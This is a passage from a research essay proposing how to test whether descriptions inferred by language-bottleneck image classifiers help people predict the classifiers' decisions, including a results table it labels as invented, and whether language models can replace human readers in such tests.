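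For 354 of the 400 puzzles, or 88 per cent, at least one description let a builder succeed. That figure reflects the best of several attempts, and the average builder succeeded only about half the time. Describers solved the new grid about 75 per cent of the time after writing their instructions. They could also see earlier descriptions that had passed this check, so they did not have to work out every puzzle alone. However, drawing a whole grid correctly is much harder than answering yes or no, and a builder who guessed would almost never succeed.

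People can therefore describe most of these visual rules well enough for others to use, but one person's description often fails. When readers try to predict a classifier's decisions from its description, some of their errors will be their own rather than the result of odd behavior by the classifier.

The successful descriptions also contained more than instructions. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases and found that instructions, remarks on what to look for, and ways to check the result were about equally common. Writers also often restated an instruction in different words. L3's captions contain nothing of this kind. A proposer could add that the other shapes don't matter, or that the circle must be red, though a longer description gives the interpreter more to misread.

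The programs that Acquaviva and colleagues tested solved at most one of 183 puzzles from words alone and at most 22 when they also had the examples. Those programs date from 2021, long before current language models, but people succeeded with the same words, which shows that the programs lacked the ability to interpret the descriptions.

### A full test for inferred descriptions

None of these human studies tests a language-bottleneck image classifier. Colin and colleagues tested image classifiers that don't infer text, as did Kim and colleagues. Hase and colleagues studied written explanations, but used text questions. A direct test could combine parts of these designs.

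Each participant would see a support set and a few practice images with the classifier's answers, then predict its answers for new query images. Everyone would see the support set because a person who had neither images nor text wouldn't know what the concept was. Any description that conveyed the concept would then seem to help people predict the classifier. Different participants would receive different text:

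- no description
- the description that the classifier inferred and is using
- the true description
- a description inferred for another problem

The classifier would use its own inferred description throughout, so its answers would be the same for all four groups. Like the unrelated heatmaps, the description from another problem is included to check whether people pay more attention simply because they have something to read. That description may also mislead them, so the group without a description remains the main baseline.

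The most important comparison is with people who read the true description. It tells them what the concept is, whereas the inferred description should tell them what the classifier will do. Suppose the true description is "a red circle is to the left of a blue square", but the classifier has inferred "a shape is to the left of a blue square". If an image shows a yellow triangle to the left of a blue square, readers of the true description will predict "no", while readers of the inferred description should predict "yes", which is the classifier's wrong answer.

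The choice of query images largely determines whether the test can detect this. ShapeWorld's ordinary negative images are too easy to reject to be much use. The test should include images on which the true and inferred descriptions disagree, and near misses that differ from a matching image in one colour, shape or position. The classifier should be right on half of the test images and wrong on the other half, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers in each group. For the counterfactual version, researchers could change one object in each image, choosing the edits so that half of them change the classifier's answer. On Birds, they would have to hide the species' names, as Kim and colleagues did.

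The invented results below would favour the design. Each figure is the percentage of the classifier's answers that participants predict.

| Text shown | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 15 | 50 |
| From another problem | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| True description | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Inferred description | 90 | 45 | 67.5 |

Readers given the inferred description foresee almost half of the classifier's errors, three times as many as readers given no description. Readers given the true description do the task better than those given none, but foresee fewer of the errors. If the classifier were right 70 per cent of the time in ordinary use, readers' predictions would match its decisions 64 per cent of the time with no description, 68 per cent with the true one and 76.5 per cent with the inferred one. Someone who compared only the first two figures might wrongly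 conclude that readers had learned something about the classifier from the true description.

If readers of the inferred description scored 95 and 5 instead, they would have learned the concept but nothing about how the classifier departs from it. It would be worse for the design if they scored about the same as the group without text, because they would not have learned even the concept. It would also count against the design if text from another problem helped readers as much as the inferred description did.

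Researchers should report results separately for problems where the inferred description is wrong. When the description is correct, even someone who understands it perfectly will predict wrongly wherever the interpreter makes an error, and such errors seem to account for most of L3's mistakes on ShapeWorld. Only the practice images could help people predict these errors, for instance by showing that the classifier often confuses left and right. If people do well on problems with wrong descriptions and badly on the rest, the descriptions are informative but the interpreter needs improvement.

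The number of participants also matters. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the standard deviation of scores between people was often 25 points or more. At 25 points, the difference between two groups of 50 would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and with groups of 200 it would be about 5. More images per person would also help. The analysis also has to allow for differences between problems, because testing a thousand people on the same three problems would reveal little about other problems.

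### Can a language model stand in for the person?

Using a language model as the reader would make these tests much cheaper. Chen and colleagues tried this with written questions. They had a model answer a question and explain its answer, and used another prompt to generate related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They define precision as the share of related questions that the model answers as its explanation implies, leaving out questions that the explanation doesn't settle.

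Precision was about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations. Some of this may come from readers knowing the right answers, because the measure doesn't subtract what they could have predicted without the explanation. As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

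The table compares language models with people as readers. It shows how closely each matched human readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reader compared with people | Factual questions | Choosing the preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched each other, so by this standard it was a reasonable substitute for them. But agreement between people was low, especially when they chose replies. The readers also had to judge what an explanation logically implies, which is a narrower task than predicting a classifier's mistakes.

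A test that uses only a model as the reader could overstate how much a person would learn. Hase and colleagues used a much older model, T5, to calculate their adjusted scores, and three of the researchers made the same predictions for 600 items. The explanation helped T5 on 159 items, but it helped the human reader on only 50 of those, often because the person could already predict the answer from the question alone. People were also better at predicting people's answers, and models at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of about 13 points.

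Current models are far more capable, but that doesn't remove this problem. A model reader from the same family as the classifier's interpreter may share its faults, and would then correctly predict errors that would surprise a person. Testing images adds another difficulty, because the agreement figures from Chen and colleagues cover only text.

A more cautious approach is to have several unrelated models make predictions for many descriptions and query images, then have people repeat a random sample of them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models predict a model's answers before and after seeing its explanation. For concept descriptions, researchers should compare people's predictions with the models' separately for images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong. If the classifier is wrong on only 5 per cent of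 images, a person and a model could agree on 95 per cent of all images and still disagree on every image it gets wrong.
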